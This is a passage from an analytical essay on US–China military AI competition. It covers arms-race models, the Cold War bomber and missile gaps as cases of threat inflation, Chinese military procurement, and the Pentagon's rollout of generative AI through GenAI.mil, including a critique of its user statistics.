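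The Pentagon could do without Claude because other companies had similar models, and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined GenAI.mil less than a month before the ruling. A similar dispute would harm the government far more if one developer were a year or more ahead of everyone else, as in the strongest versions of the developer-centered view. Aschenbrenner proposed that the government take over the leading AI laboratories. A takeover would settle who was in charge, but Johansen and Kruck's theory implies that the government would lose some of the independent expertise that produced the lead.

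The theory applies to advanced democracies. A Chinese company would probably find it harder to refuse its government, though China could also lose some expertise through tight control. In the United States, the armed forces can use a lead in frontier AI only after a company and the government agree on terms. If they later fall out, the replacement model needs its own security review, and the units that relied on the old model have to learn where the new one makes mistakes.

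## The view that fear of falling behind is dangerous even when adoption is slow

Paul Scharre thinks governments can do serious harm before anyone knows who will gain most from military AI, or how soon. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. The spending figures behind his argument have since changed a lot, but slow adoption does little to weaken his main point.

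### Spending and the arms-race label

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre relied on a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that spending would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of total military spending, far short of Wallace's 10 percent. In the later 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said that such a small share was "not even a priority" and that the Pentagon had no good figure of its own.

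The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 totals $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the year before, and includes $75 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports another category of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems. That is nearly 4 percent of the request, though the category is broader than the one Bloomberg measured for 2020.

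Some of this growth is less dramatic than it looks. The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which runs the drone program, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, but Task & Purpose quotes a Pentagon official saying that the request brings all uncrewed programs together for the first time. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the base budget. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the total request depends on reconciliation, a separate procedure in Congress. Without that money, the Pentagon's budget would grow by about 9 percent before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold.

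Wallace also requires the rival's spending to jump at the same time, and the rivalry to be the cause. The request therefore doesn't show that an AI arms race has begun, but Scharre's low spending figures are no longer good evidence against one.

### From belief in a race to weaker testing

Suppose a force needs 18 months to test a new system, but its leaders cut six months of tests because they believe a rival will field a similar system in 12. If the rival actually needs 36 months, the leaders have accepted the extra risk for nothing. The rival then sees the system in use two years before its own will be ready, which gives it a reason to hurry too. Both sides are slow in this example, and the harm comes from one side's mistake about the other.

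Scharre gives poison gas as a historical example. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on them. The weapons increased soldiers' suffering on both sides without giving either side much advantage.

Scharre acknowledges that armed forces also have good reasons to resist this pressure, because they want weapons that work and forces they can control. But they tolerate accidents more readily than most organizations. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the force.

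When Scharre made this argument, he had no clear case of a government cutting AI tests because it believed it was in a race. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is close to such a case, since it describes a race and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. But the same leadership wanted less bureaucracy in general, so fear of China may explain only part of the change.

### Why rivals look stronger than they are

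Threat inflation is official or public belief in a rival capability greater than the evidence supports. It doesn't require anyone to lie.

AI makes honest mistakes about a rival's capabilities likely because much of the capability is in software. Two drones of the same model can look identical even if only one can find a target by itself. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that Chinese military AI is especially hard to assess because it is mostly intangible, changes quickly and remains secret.

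Observers may then rely on what a government chooses to show. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets meant to fly beside piloted ones. A parade is evidence that a vehicle exists, but it reveals little about how many there are or whether ordinary units can use them.

Military planners have to prepare for what a rival could do, which is often more than it will do. Underestimating an enemy may lose a war, while overestimating it usually just costs taxpayers money. The armed services also compete for budgets, and a frightening estimate helps whichever service would buy the weapons to counter the threat. Companies that sell drones or AI have a similar interest. Pressures of all these kinds affected American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s.

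### The bomber gap

At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison jet bombers past the stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, which implied a total of up to 40. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says American forecasts then rose sharply. In March 1956, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 Bisons and 300 propeller-driven Bear heavy bombers by mid-1959. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and kept about 100 Bears in service through the Cold War. A 1954 forecast of about 100 jet heavy bombers, made before the show, was much closer.

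The correction began in July 1956, when the U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The photographs showed no Bison bombers at any of them, although the US Air Force had claimed there were almost 100. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the photographs let the White House refuse Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers.

The U-2 was secret, however, so officials could not explain why their figures had changed. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old numbers to get money, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to save it. Forecasts also took longer to correct than counts, because the 1956 photographs could show which bombers the Soviet Union had but not how many it planned to build. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a note by the president's son, who worked in the White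 House, shows that the 1957 estimate still predicted 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The 1958 estimate cut this to between 100 and 200.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) describes the forecasts that followed. The table lists them alongside the bomber forecasts.

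| Forecast made | What US intelligence forecast | What it found later |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built |
| March 1956 | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built, and about 100 Bears kept in service |
| December 1957 | The Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | 10–25 ICBM launchers in September 1961, a figure it later lowered |
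| February 1960 | 140–200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | The same 10–25 launchers |

The 1957 figure described what the Soviet Union could do, but even the 1960 forecast of what it probably would do was about 6 to 20 times too high.

In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote that the evidence on the missile's development and testing was reasonably firm, but that the evidence on its production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too important to leave them out. The CIA had consulted 40 outside missile experts in 1958 and 1959, but they could not make up for the missing evidence.

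Because the analysts could not watch most of the Soviet Union, they sensibly reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. But they wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would use their abilities to the full, and so estimated a large, steady build-up. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

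The correction came suddenly in mid-1961, about three and a half years after the first large forecast. Censors blacked out the CIA paper's explanation, but Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites.

Military AI today presents a similar problem. Outsiders can learn a lot about Chinese models and prototypes, because companies release their models and the government shows prototypes in parades. They know much less about which units use AI and how well, which satellite photographs can't show.

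### Chinese procurement records

American commentary often presents China's system as free of the delays that hold back the Pentagon. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, for example, claims that China can put its technology industry to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first.

The best public evidence on this is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to find ships and submarines, predict unrest abroad, create deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many requests gave suppliers only three to six months.

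The requests are strong evidence of broad, fast experimentation, but most had small budgets and none was for a major weapons system. Many also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies. An army that could order its technology industry to work would not need to request bids. Civilian companies do take part, though. An earlier CSET study of contract awards found that nearly three-quarters of 338 suppliers had no declared state ownership.

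Probasco and her colleagues say they can't tell how far the PLA has succeeded in adopting any of this. Shorter articles based on the same research are less careful. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article that QOSHE reposted, says the PLA "is delivering", but its first example is a drone swarm still in development. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, and cites requests to deploy them. Such requests are better evidence of adoption than requests for research, but they don't show that the PLA is using the models yet.

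A Chinese analyst who read only the Pentagon's announcements about Replicator would have expected thousands of drones by August 2025, but the program had delivered hundreds.

### What Chinese experts say about both countries

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA members or people at its academies wrote 20 of those, and defense-industry researchers wrote another 16.

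Steckler would recognize their complaints. Writers from a naval academy said that some military data was still on paper. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for over four decades, so it had little combat data for training AI, and that its exercises were too unlike real fighting to provide it. They also criticized the PLA's sensors and testing standards. Writers at Tsinghua University, one of China's leading technical universities, described the country's military AI as "still in its infancy", though Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement.

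Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. Several based this partly on public reports of American tests, so they may have overestimated the Pentagon's progress, just as Americans overestimate the PLA's. Most of those who discussed strategic stability feared that AI would encourage arms racing and preemptive strikes. They still favored developing it because they saw it as China's best chance of winning a future war.

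These articles have limits as evidence. They predate the spread of chatbots, and their authors may not have known about secret programs. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted some recommendations as signs of weakness, but a writer can recommend better sensors without thinking the present ones are bad. Chinese researchers, like American ones, may also get more money if their country seems to be behind.

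The articles cast doubt on the idea that China is uniquely willing to trust machines. Scharre said in the 80,000 Hours interview that Chinese officers he had talked to were skeptical of AI and wanted people to supervise it. He was more worried that the PLA would take risks with testing because it felt behind, or because President Xi Jinping had ordered a system into service. In the Lawfare podcast, Bresnick described a similar concern in the United States that China will cut corners to catch up. If each side expects the other to skip tests, each has a reason to skip them too, even though experts in both countries distrust the technology.

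### The cost of underestimating a rival

Alarm about a rival's progress is sometimes justified. American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Even the fear of a missile gap was partly justified, since the Soviet Union had built an ICBM and American bomber bases were vulnerable to attack.

Scharre (2026) now argues that the United States will not have the advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Cheap drones already let smaller states and armed groups do far more damage than before, as the war with Iran showed. This is compatible with his earlier argument, because a country that is really losing an advantage can still react dangerously to the loss. His warning about drones also rests on evidence from combat, which is much better than evidence from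 a parade.

Slow adoption makes it more dangerous to underestimate a rival. If the Pentagon needs ten years to respond to a new capability, it can't wait until the evidence is certain. *China's AI Arsenal* adds that the PLA will learn from rapid experiments even if some systems fail, so a disappointing system today could lead to a good one later.

This is a strong argument for preparing early, but a weaker one for skipping tests. Probasco and her colleagues recommend faster prototyping, decoys, protection against Chinese sensors, and talks about how each side uses AI to support decisions. Decoys and protected communications would be useful even if the Chinese systems turned out to be poor. Fielding an autonomous weapon hastily would risk accidents whether or not the gap was real.

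### Telling a real gap from an imagined one

A claim about a rival's AI is only as strong as the stage of adoption that the evidence reaches.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, parade or state media report | Leaders want others to believe in the capability | Whether it works at all |
| Request for bids | Part of the armed force wants it | Whether any supplier can provide it |
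| Contract and delivery | The force owns it | Whether soldiers use it, as with the Army's Shadow drones |
| New courses, units and doctrine | The force is reorganizing around it | How good the force has become |
| Repeated unscripted exercises, or combat | How well it performs | Whether it would work against a different enemy |

Most public evidence about the PLA falls in the first three rows. The fourth row deserves more attention because effective use requires changes that are hard to hide completely. An army that relied on AI for targeting would have to train thousands of people, write manuals and repair equipment.

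Failing to find such signs is informative only if there was a good chance of finding them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has fielded a system. If the analyst's sources would notice the training for a fielded system 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 17 percent. If they would notice it only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 47 percent. The CIA was in the second position until 1961. An honest estimate in that position is a wide range that gives the low end as much prominence as the high end.

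Comparisons also have to use the same stage for both countries. In the late 1950s, people compared estimates of what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build, and both figures were guesses. Today, comparing China's requests for bids with the Pentagon's delivered equipment can make China look more ambitious, while comparing American models with Chinese complaints can make China look far behind. Both comparisons are weak evidence of which force uses AI better.

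Even good evidence may not settle the public argument. Probasco and her colleagues left out citations because the material was sensitive, and the Chinese documents they used are no longer online, so other people can't easily check their findings. A government may know more but be unable to reveal it, as with the U-2 photographs in 1956. If American spies learned from inside a Chinese network that an AI system did not work, publishing this could end their access.

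## What drives an arms race: the rival or momentum at home

New units and training manuals can show that a rival has adopted an AI system, but not why it wanted one. Theories of arms races give two main reasons. In the action-reaction account, each side arms because the other does. In the bureaucratic momentum account, armed services, firms and legislators at home drive weapons programs, and the rival mostly serves as a justification. The views of military AI competition diverge on this question because organizational friction affects the two drivers differently.

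Rivalry and domestic momentum are easy to confuse because a government can watch its rival closely and still buy what its own armed services already wanted. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), the Cold War strategist Colin Gray accepted that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, yet described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programs.

### Richardson's equations

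Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that became the standard model of action and reaction:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the amounts of arms that countries A and B have at time t, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those amounts change.
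- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
- a and b measure how strongly expense and fatigue hold each country back as its own arms grow.
- g and h are grievances, the hostility that would make each country arm even if the other had nothing. A contented country has a negative value.

The race settles down if ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose A permanently adds one unit of arms. B eventually adds l/b units in reply, and A then adds k/a units for each of those, so A's original unit leads it to add another kl/ab units. Each round is smaller than the last if kl/ab is less than one, and bigger if it is more than one.

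The table works this out for two identical countries that start with no arms. Time is in years and the units are arbitrary.

| Case | k and l | a and b | g and h | Arms after 3 years | Arms after 6 years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reaction | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | Settles at 10 |
| Mild reaction, half speed | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 7.8 | 9.5 | Settles at 10 |
| Strong reaction | 3 | 2 | 10 | 191 | 4,024 | Doubles about every 8 months |
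| Strong reaction, half speed | 1.5 | 1 | 5 | 35 | 191 | Doubles about every 17 months |
| Strong reaction, higher costs | 3 | 4 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | Settles at 10 |
| Mild reaction, but each side sees double the rival's true arms | 2 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 60 | Grows by 10 a year without settling |

Friction that slows everything equally changes only the timing of an arms race. A stable race still ends at the same level, and an unstable one still escalates without limit. This holds even if only one country is slow, because halving k and a together halves both kl and ab, which doesn't change which is larger. A slow Pentagon facing a faster Chinese military would therefore not make an unstable race stable.

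Friction can stop a race by raising a and b, but only if the burden grows with the size of the force. If every additional drone needs another trained pilot and another mechanic, each purchase makes the next one harder. A security review that delays every product by a year does not become a greater burden as the force grows, so it belongs in the half-speed rows. The slow-adoption view therefore needs evidence that AI gets harder to add as a force acquires more of it, not just evidence of long delays. For software, the reverse may be true once the networks and data are in place.

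The last row concerns threat inflation. If each side overestimates the other by a factor of two, k and l double, which brings the mild case to the exact edge of instability even though neither country has become more hostile. Any further exaggeration would make it unstable. Friction does not correct these overestimates, and if rivals react to announcements and purchases, delays in training hardly enter the equations.

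Richardson also tried a version in which each country responds to the gap between its arms and its rival's, rather than to the rival's total. In that version, arms levels always settle. With a gap response of 3 and the same costs and grievances as in the strong case, both sides stop at 5. So competition is safer when governments only want to match their rivals than when they treat every enemy weapon as a reason to build more of their own.

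### The evidence for action and reaction

Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. The combined defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, according to figures reproduced in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes. Annual growth rose from about 3 percent to 21 percent before adjusting for inflation, well past the 10 percent threshold that Wallace later used to define an arms race. When Richardson plotted each year's increase against the total, the four points fell almost on a straight line, as the model predicts for an unstable race.

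Richardson had only four data points, and his method hid whether the rival or momentum at home drove the growth. He treated the two alliances as identical and added their equations together. In the strong case in the table, the two countries always have equal arms, so 3y − 2x + 10 is the same as x + 10. A country with no rival would follow that equation too, if its armed services and firms enlarged the budget in proportion to the budget's size. Smith notes more generally that rapid growth on both sides may come from a military-industrial complex in each country, or from both countries responding to a third.

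The two explanations lead to different predictions when one side changes course. If B disarmed completely, A's equation in the strong case would become dx/dt = −2x + 10, and x would fall to 5. A country driven by momentum at home would keep arming. The end of the bomber gap was a small test of this. The White House refused to buy more B-52s, which fits action and reaction, but the Air Force kept asking for them, which fits momentum.

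Smith reports that most surveys of later statistical work find limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's in military spending. India and Pakistan fitted such equations better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. These failures don't refute the model, because the results also depend on researchers' choices, such as which exchange rate and time lag to use. A determined researcher can also vary those choices until some version of the model fits.

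Another difficulty is that states in Richardson's equations react automatically, as Fearon notes. Richardson himself said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are useful for working out what kind of friction would matter, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular American or Chinese program was a reaction to the rival.

### Production lines, services and laboratories

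In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, the political scientist James Kurth (1984) tested strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. He contributed two economic explanations, both domestic. Under the "follow-on imperative", a company whose production line is about to run out of work gets a contract for a successor weapon. Under the "bail-out imperative", the government gives a contract to a producer in financial trouble. In both cases, the timing depends on the company's orders rather than on Soviet actions.

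*Unseen Cost* (2009), a report by the American aerospace trade association AIA, warned that a company can close or sell a military production line in weeks, while the lost skills take years to rebuild. A government that expects to need fighters in ten years may therefore be wise to keep buying some now. The warning could still be right even though AIA's members would receive the orders.

Costs also make programs hard to trim. *How Elastic is the Government's Demand for Weapons* compared revised cost estimates with the quantities the Pentagon later bought. It estimates that when a weapon's cost rises by 10 percent, the Pentagon buys only about 5.5 percent fewer, so total spending on it goes up. Cutting an order by 10 percent saves only about 8 percent of the money. Domestic pressure would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the country needs the weapon.

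Kurth did not think production lines explained everything. Strategic and bureaucratic reasons seemed to better explain the American decision to build MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Curtiss-Wright was once the second-largest manufacturer in the United States and a leading defense contractor, but it collapsed as a defense contractor. Its collapse counts against any theory in which the government always rescues its suppliers, and Gholz (2000), in *The Curtiss-Wright Corporation and Cold War-Era Defense Procurement*, uses it to argue against the idea of a military-industrial complex. *The Many Lines of Defense* offers a looser account that is consistent with such cases, in which weapons emerge from a shifting balance among the companies that build them, the services that use them and the legislators who fund them.

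Graham Allison and Frederic Morris's 1975 article *Exploring the Determinants of Military Weapons* treats a country's arsenal as largely the product of organizations, chiefly the military services, each with its own missions, routines and budget to protect. On this account, an air force develops bombers because it is used to flying them, and such habits also shape the response to a rival's new weapon. The American services had already shown this pattern in March 1948, when their chiefs met at Key West to divide up military roles. The Air Force and Navy fought over nuclear bombers, and War on the Rocks, a defense publication, expects AI to revive such disputes over roles.

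In *Innovation and the Arms Race*, Matthew Evangelista (1989) compared the origins of American and Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, which were meant for battlefield use, and found different drivers. In the United States, scientists and weapons designers pushed for the weapons and then had to win over officers and politicians. In the Soviet Union, the push came from the top, usually in response to a foreign development. The Americans generally introduced new military technology first, and the Soviets reacted.

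The notes to *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited* (Evangelista, 1989) include two cases in which weapons programs advanced before the president had approved or announced a policy for them. The syllabus for a 1947–48 course on atomic weapons at the US Army's staff college gave no sign that they might support troops in battle, so the Army was evidently not demanding them. Some of the weapons were secretly in Britain and the Mediterranean by spring 1952, more than a year before the president approved a national policy for using them. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, but a year earlier a brokerage firm was already telling investors that missile-defense funding had risen by 57 percent over the previous year and was due to double in the next.

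If Evangelista is right, the Soviet Union followed the lead of American laboratories during the Cold War, while the United States hardly reacted to Soviet weapons. In Richardson's terms, the American k, which measures how strongly the United States responded to Soviet arms, was close to zero. With k at zero, kl can never exceed ab, so the two countries cannot drive each other into a spiral. An American decision to stop would then have slowed both countries, while a Soviet decision to stop would have had little effect. But two or three cases are thin evidence for such a strong conclusion, and American scientists knew about the Soviet threat when they chose their projects.

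### Slow to start and hard to stop

The same institutions produce both organizational friction and bureaucratic momentum, though the two seem like opposites. A new program needs agreement from a service, a budget office, several committees of Congress and a contractor. Once they have all agreed, the program has many defenders, and ending it requires their agreement again. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, blames both inertia and entrenched interests for a system in which contractors prefer predictable short-term profits to innovation.

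The Army's Apache–Shadow pairing and the Air Force's Global Hawk drone both lasted longer than they should have in this way. In Richardson's equations, programs that are hard to end lower a and b, because existing arms then do less to limit new ones. In the mild case, both countries settle at 20 instead of 10 if a and b fall from 2 to 1.5, and they never settle if a and b fall to 1. The difficulty of ending programs can therefore undo the restraint that friction provided when they began.

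A threat from abroad can still help a program succeed. Gustavo Dall'Agnol's *Defence Economics and Innovation* tests this on the B-2 bomber, the F-35 fighter and Future Combat Systems, the Army's canceled plan for a networked family of vehicles. It finds that technical feasibility and political consensus at home are together enough to explain success or failure, but that a higher external threat makes success more likely. This suggests that a rival helps a program win support, while domestic politics determines what the country buys.

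### AI decisions since 2017

The main American decisions look like this when sorted by what might have caused them.

| Decision | What a rival had done | What was happening at home |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2017 | China and Russia were working on military AI, but China did not publish its national AI plan until July | Analysts had more drone footage than they could watch |
| Replicator, 2023 | China had built up large numbers of ships, aircraft and missiles | The services insisted on their own contracting rules, and their committee chose the aircraft |
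| LUCAS attack drone, 2025 | Iran had proved the Shahed in combat | A program for faster purchases was available |
| GenAI.mil, December 2025 | No particular step stands out | Companies had finished products to sell, and staff already used them in private life |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | The strategy describes a race but its list of obstacles is about American rules | New leaders wanted less bureaucracy in general |
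| Drone request for fiscal year 2027 | Drones had changed the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East | The request gathers existing programs together and relies mostly on money outside the base budget |

LUCAS is the clearest example of a reaction to a rival, since its maker copied the enemy's weapon. However, that enemy was Iran, and a copied airframe is little evidence about AI. Replicator also began as a response to a rival, because Kathleen Hicks presented it as a way to offset China's advantage in numbers. But the military services shaped what it delivered more than the rivalry with China did.

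Maven is harder to classify. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* recounts that Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who started Maven, had asked how the United States should respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if badly. Work was reacting to what he expected a rival to do rather than to something a rival had done. But Maven's task of sorting drone footage solved an American problem that would have existed without China.

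Officials' statements are limited evidence of whether the rival or momentum at home drives an arms race. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a Pentagon under secretary, called for more spending on AI while saying that the country was not yet in an AI arms race. Two years later Will Roper, who oversaw the Air Force's weapons buying, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". James Lewis of CEPA thinks such declarations are usually a way to press for money or criticize whoever is in office. The same doubt applies to the congressional commission that in 2024 proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the proposal as reflecting a belief that the race has already begun. But the commission's job is to study the risks of competition with China, so it would be expected to give rivalry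 with China as its reason.

The Chinese experts whose articles Bresnick reviewed judged China's progress partly against American tests, as one would expect from Evangelista's account of the Soviet Union. But many of the PLA's requests for bids were for tools to find ships and submarines, which would be useful against the US Navy whether or not it had any AI. China may be using AI to counter American weapons that are decades old. That would still be a reaction to the United States, but American restraint on AI alone would not end it.

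Prestige may also drive an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that scholars have compared AI with the space race, in which both superpowers spent heavily on achievements with limited military value. A government could pursue AI to be seen as the leader, without responding to a rival's arms or to pressure from its own contractors.

Russia and Ukraine are the clearest case of rivals reacting to each other. Jamming cut the link between drones and their pilots, so both sides turned to AI that could keep a drone on course without that link. Each side could see within weeks what the other had changed, and few people defended programs that no longer worked. Neither condition holds in the peacetime competition between the United States and China, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether that competition is a real arms race or ordinary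 modernization. Evidence since 2017 suggests that fear of China has helped AI programs get started in Washington, but that the armed services, firms and budget rules have done more to shape them.

Momentum could grow as the money moves into factories. Lockheed Martin is opening or upgrading more than 20 facilities this year and has over 13,000 suppliers, according to material from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Those plants make missiles and interceptors, but tens of billions of dollars for drones would create similar jobs for members of Congress to defend. Kurth's argument applies less well to AI models, which have no assembly line to keep busy. The Pentagon's removal of Claude also suggests that software suppliers are easier to drop.

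### Documents that would tell the two apart

Officials' public justifications are almost useless for telling whether a rival or momentum at home drives an arms race, because we would expect officials to mention China in either case. Dated internal records would be much better evidence.

| Document | What would point to the rival | What would point to momentum |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal for the program | It follows a new intelligence report and names a specific capability to counter | It predates the report, and China appears only in later drafts |
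| Budget drafts | The amount changes when estimates of the rival change | The amount follows last year's share for each service |
| Company production schedules | The contract begins when the threat appears | The contract begins when an older line is about to close |
| Reviews after a threat estimate falls | Officials shrink or cancel the program | Officials keep the program and find another reason for it |

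The final row is the most informative because it is the real-world version of setting y to zero. It also requires a government to lower its estimate of a rival, which governments rarely do in public. The equivalent evidence for China would be the PLA's internal assessments of American AI and the dates when it changed its plans in response. Procurement notices show what a unit wanted, but seldom who first requested it or why.

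To compare the superpowers, Evangelista had to rely on declassified intelligence, designers' memoirs and Nikita Khrushchev's taped recollections, decades after the decisions were made. Congress could learn sooner, at least in part, whether the rival or momentum at home is driving American AI programs. It could require the military to cite the intelligence estimate behind each large AI budget request and to state what finding about the rival would justify a smaller request.

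## Has generative AI spread faster than earlier military technology?

No move by China or Russia seems to have prompted GenAI.mil, yet by September 2026 more than half of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it. If armed forces can now take up a technology within months, the long delays with radio and aircraft carriers may be a poor guide to AI. The answer depends on which of four levels of adoption one measures:

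- **Access:** staff can open the tool.
- **Routine use:** they use it on most working days.
- **Changed workflows:** an office organizes its work differently because of the tool.
- **Changed ways of fighting:** units, tactics or doctrine are different.

Pentagon staff gained access to generative AI very quickly, and routine use has probably grown quickly too. But the public evidence on workflows is mostly anecdotal, and the Maven program, the strongest combat example, began in 2017.

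### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon first responded to chatbots in August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, by setting up Task Force Lima to evaluate and monitor generative AI. When the task force closed in December 2024, units were running trials but struggling to expand them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) attributed this difficulty to a lack of computing power, purchasing rules written for hardware, and security approvals that could not keep up with the technology in its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). MeriTalk reported that a new office, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, then received about $100 million, including $35 million for trials of frontier models.

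The Air Force had meanwhile built its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, and opened it in June 2024. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon used it before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. But in April 2025, four months after Task Force Lima recommended expanding NIPRGPT, the Army blocked it from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns. Some AI companies also complained that the Air Force was building something it could have bought.

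In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with frontier developers, including OpenAI and Google. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December with Google's Gemini. It opened 54 days after the launch order, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay by Joshua Marcuse, who directs defense strategy at Google's public-sector business. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that NIPRGPT's users had three weeks to move their work elsewhere and no tool for exporting it.

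Other companies' models took longer to arrive. The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal, and in June *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that the launch was only weeks away. ChatGPT went live on 31 August, after the months of security testing that Tucker described. Grok, from one of Elon Musk's companies, joined the same day. Both were cleared for sensitive unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

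Security review still causes long delays, but mostly when a new supplier joins. An approved supplier can update its product much faster. Marcuse writes that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May. ChatGPT, by contrast, took almost seven months to go from announcement to launch.

### What the user figures count

Officials have used the word "users" for several different things.

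| Date | Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 80,000 | Air Force and Space Force members who had tried NIPRGPT |
| December 2025 | 700,000 | Everyone who had ever used NIPRGPT |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil |
| April 2026 | 1.2 million | The same |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | The same |
| May and June 2026 | 1.5 million | Everyone at the Pentagon who had used AI tools |
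| June 2026 | 1.6 million | Everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil |
| July to September 2026 | 1.7 million | The same |
| September 2026 | About 500,000 | People who use generative AI nearly every day |
| One week in September 2026 | Over 2 million | Reported as users in that week, which conflicts with the 1.7 million total |

Most of these figures are running totals. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported over a million "unique users" in February, and in June CDAO put the number who "have used" the portal at more than 1.6 million. Both totals include anyone who tried it once in December and never returned.

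The claim that 1.5 million people use the Pentagon's AI every day is almost certainly wrong. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made it in June, and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* also described them as daily users. But *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Michael had already given the same number in May as the Pentagon's whole AI user base. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that the GenAI.mil portal had processed only about 57 million prompts by late May. At one prompt a day each, 1.5 million people would have sent that many in 38 days, but the portal had been open for more than five months.

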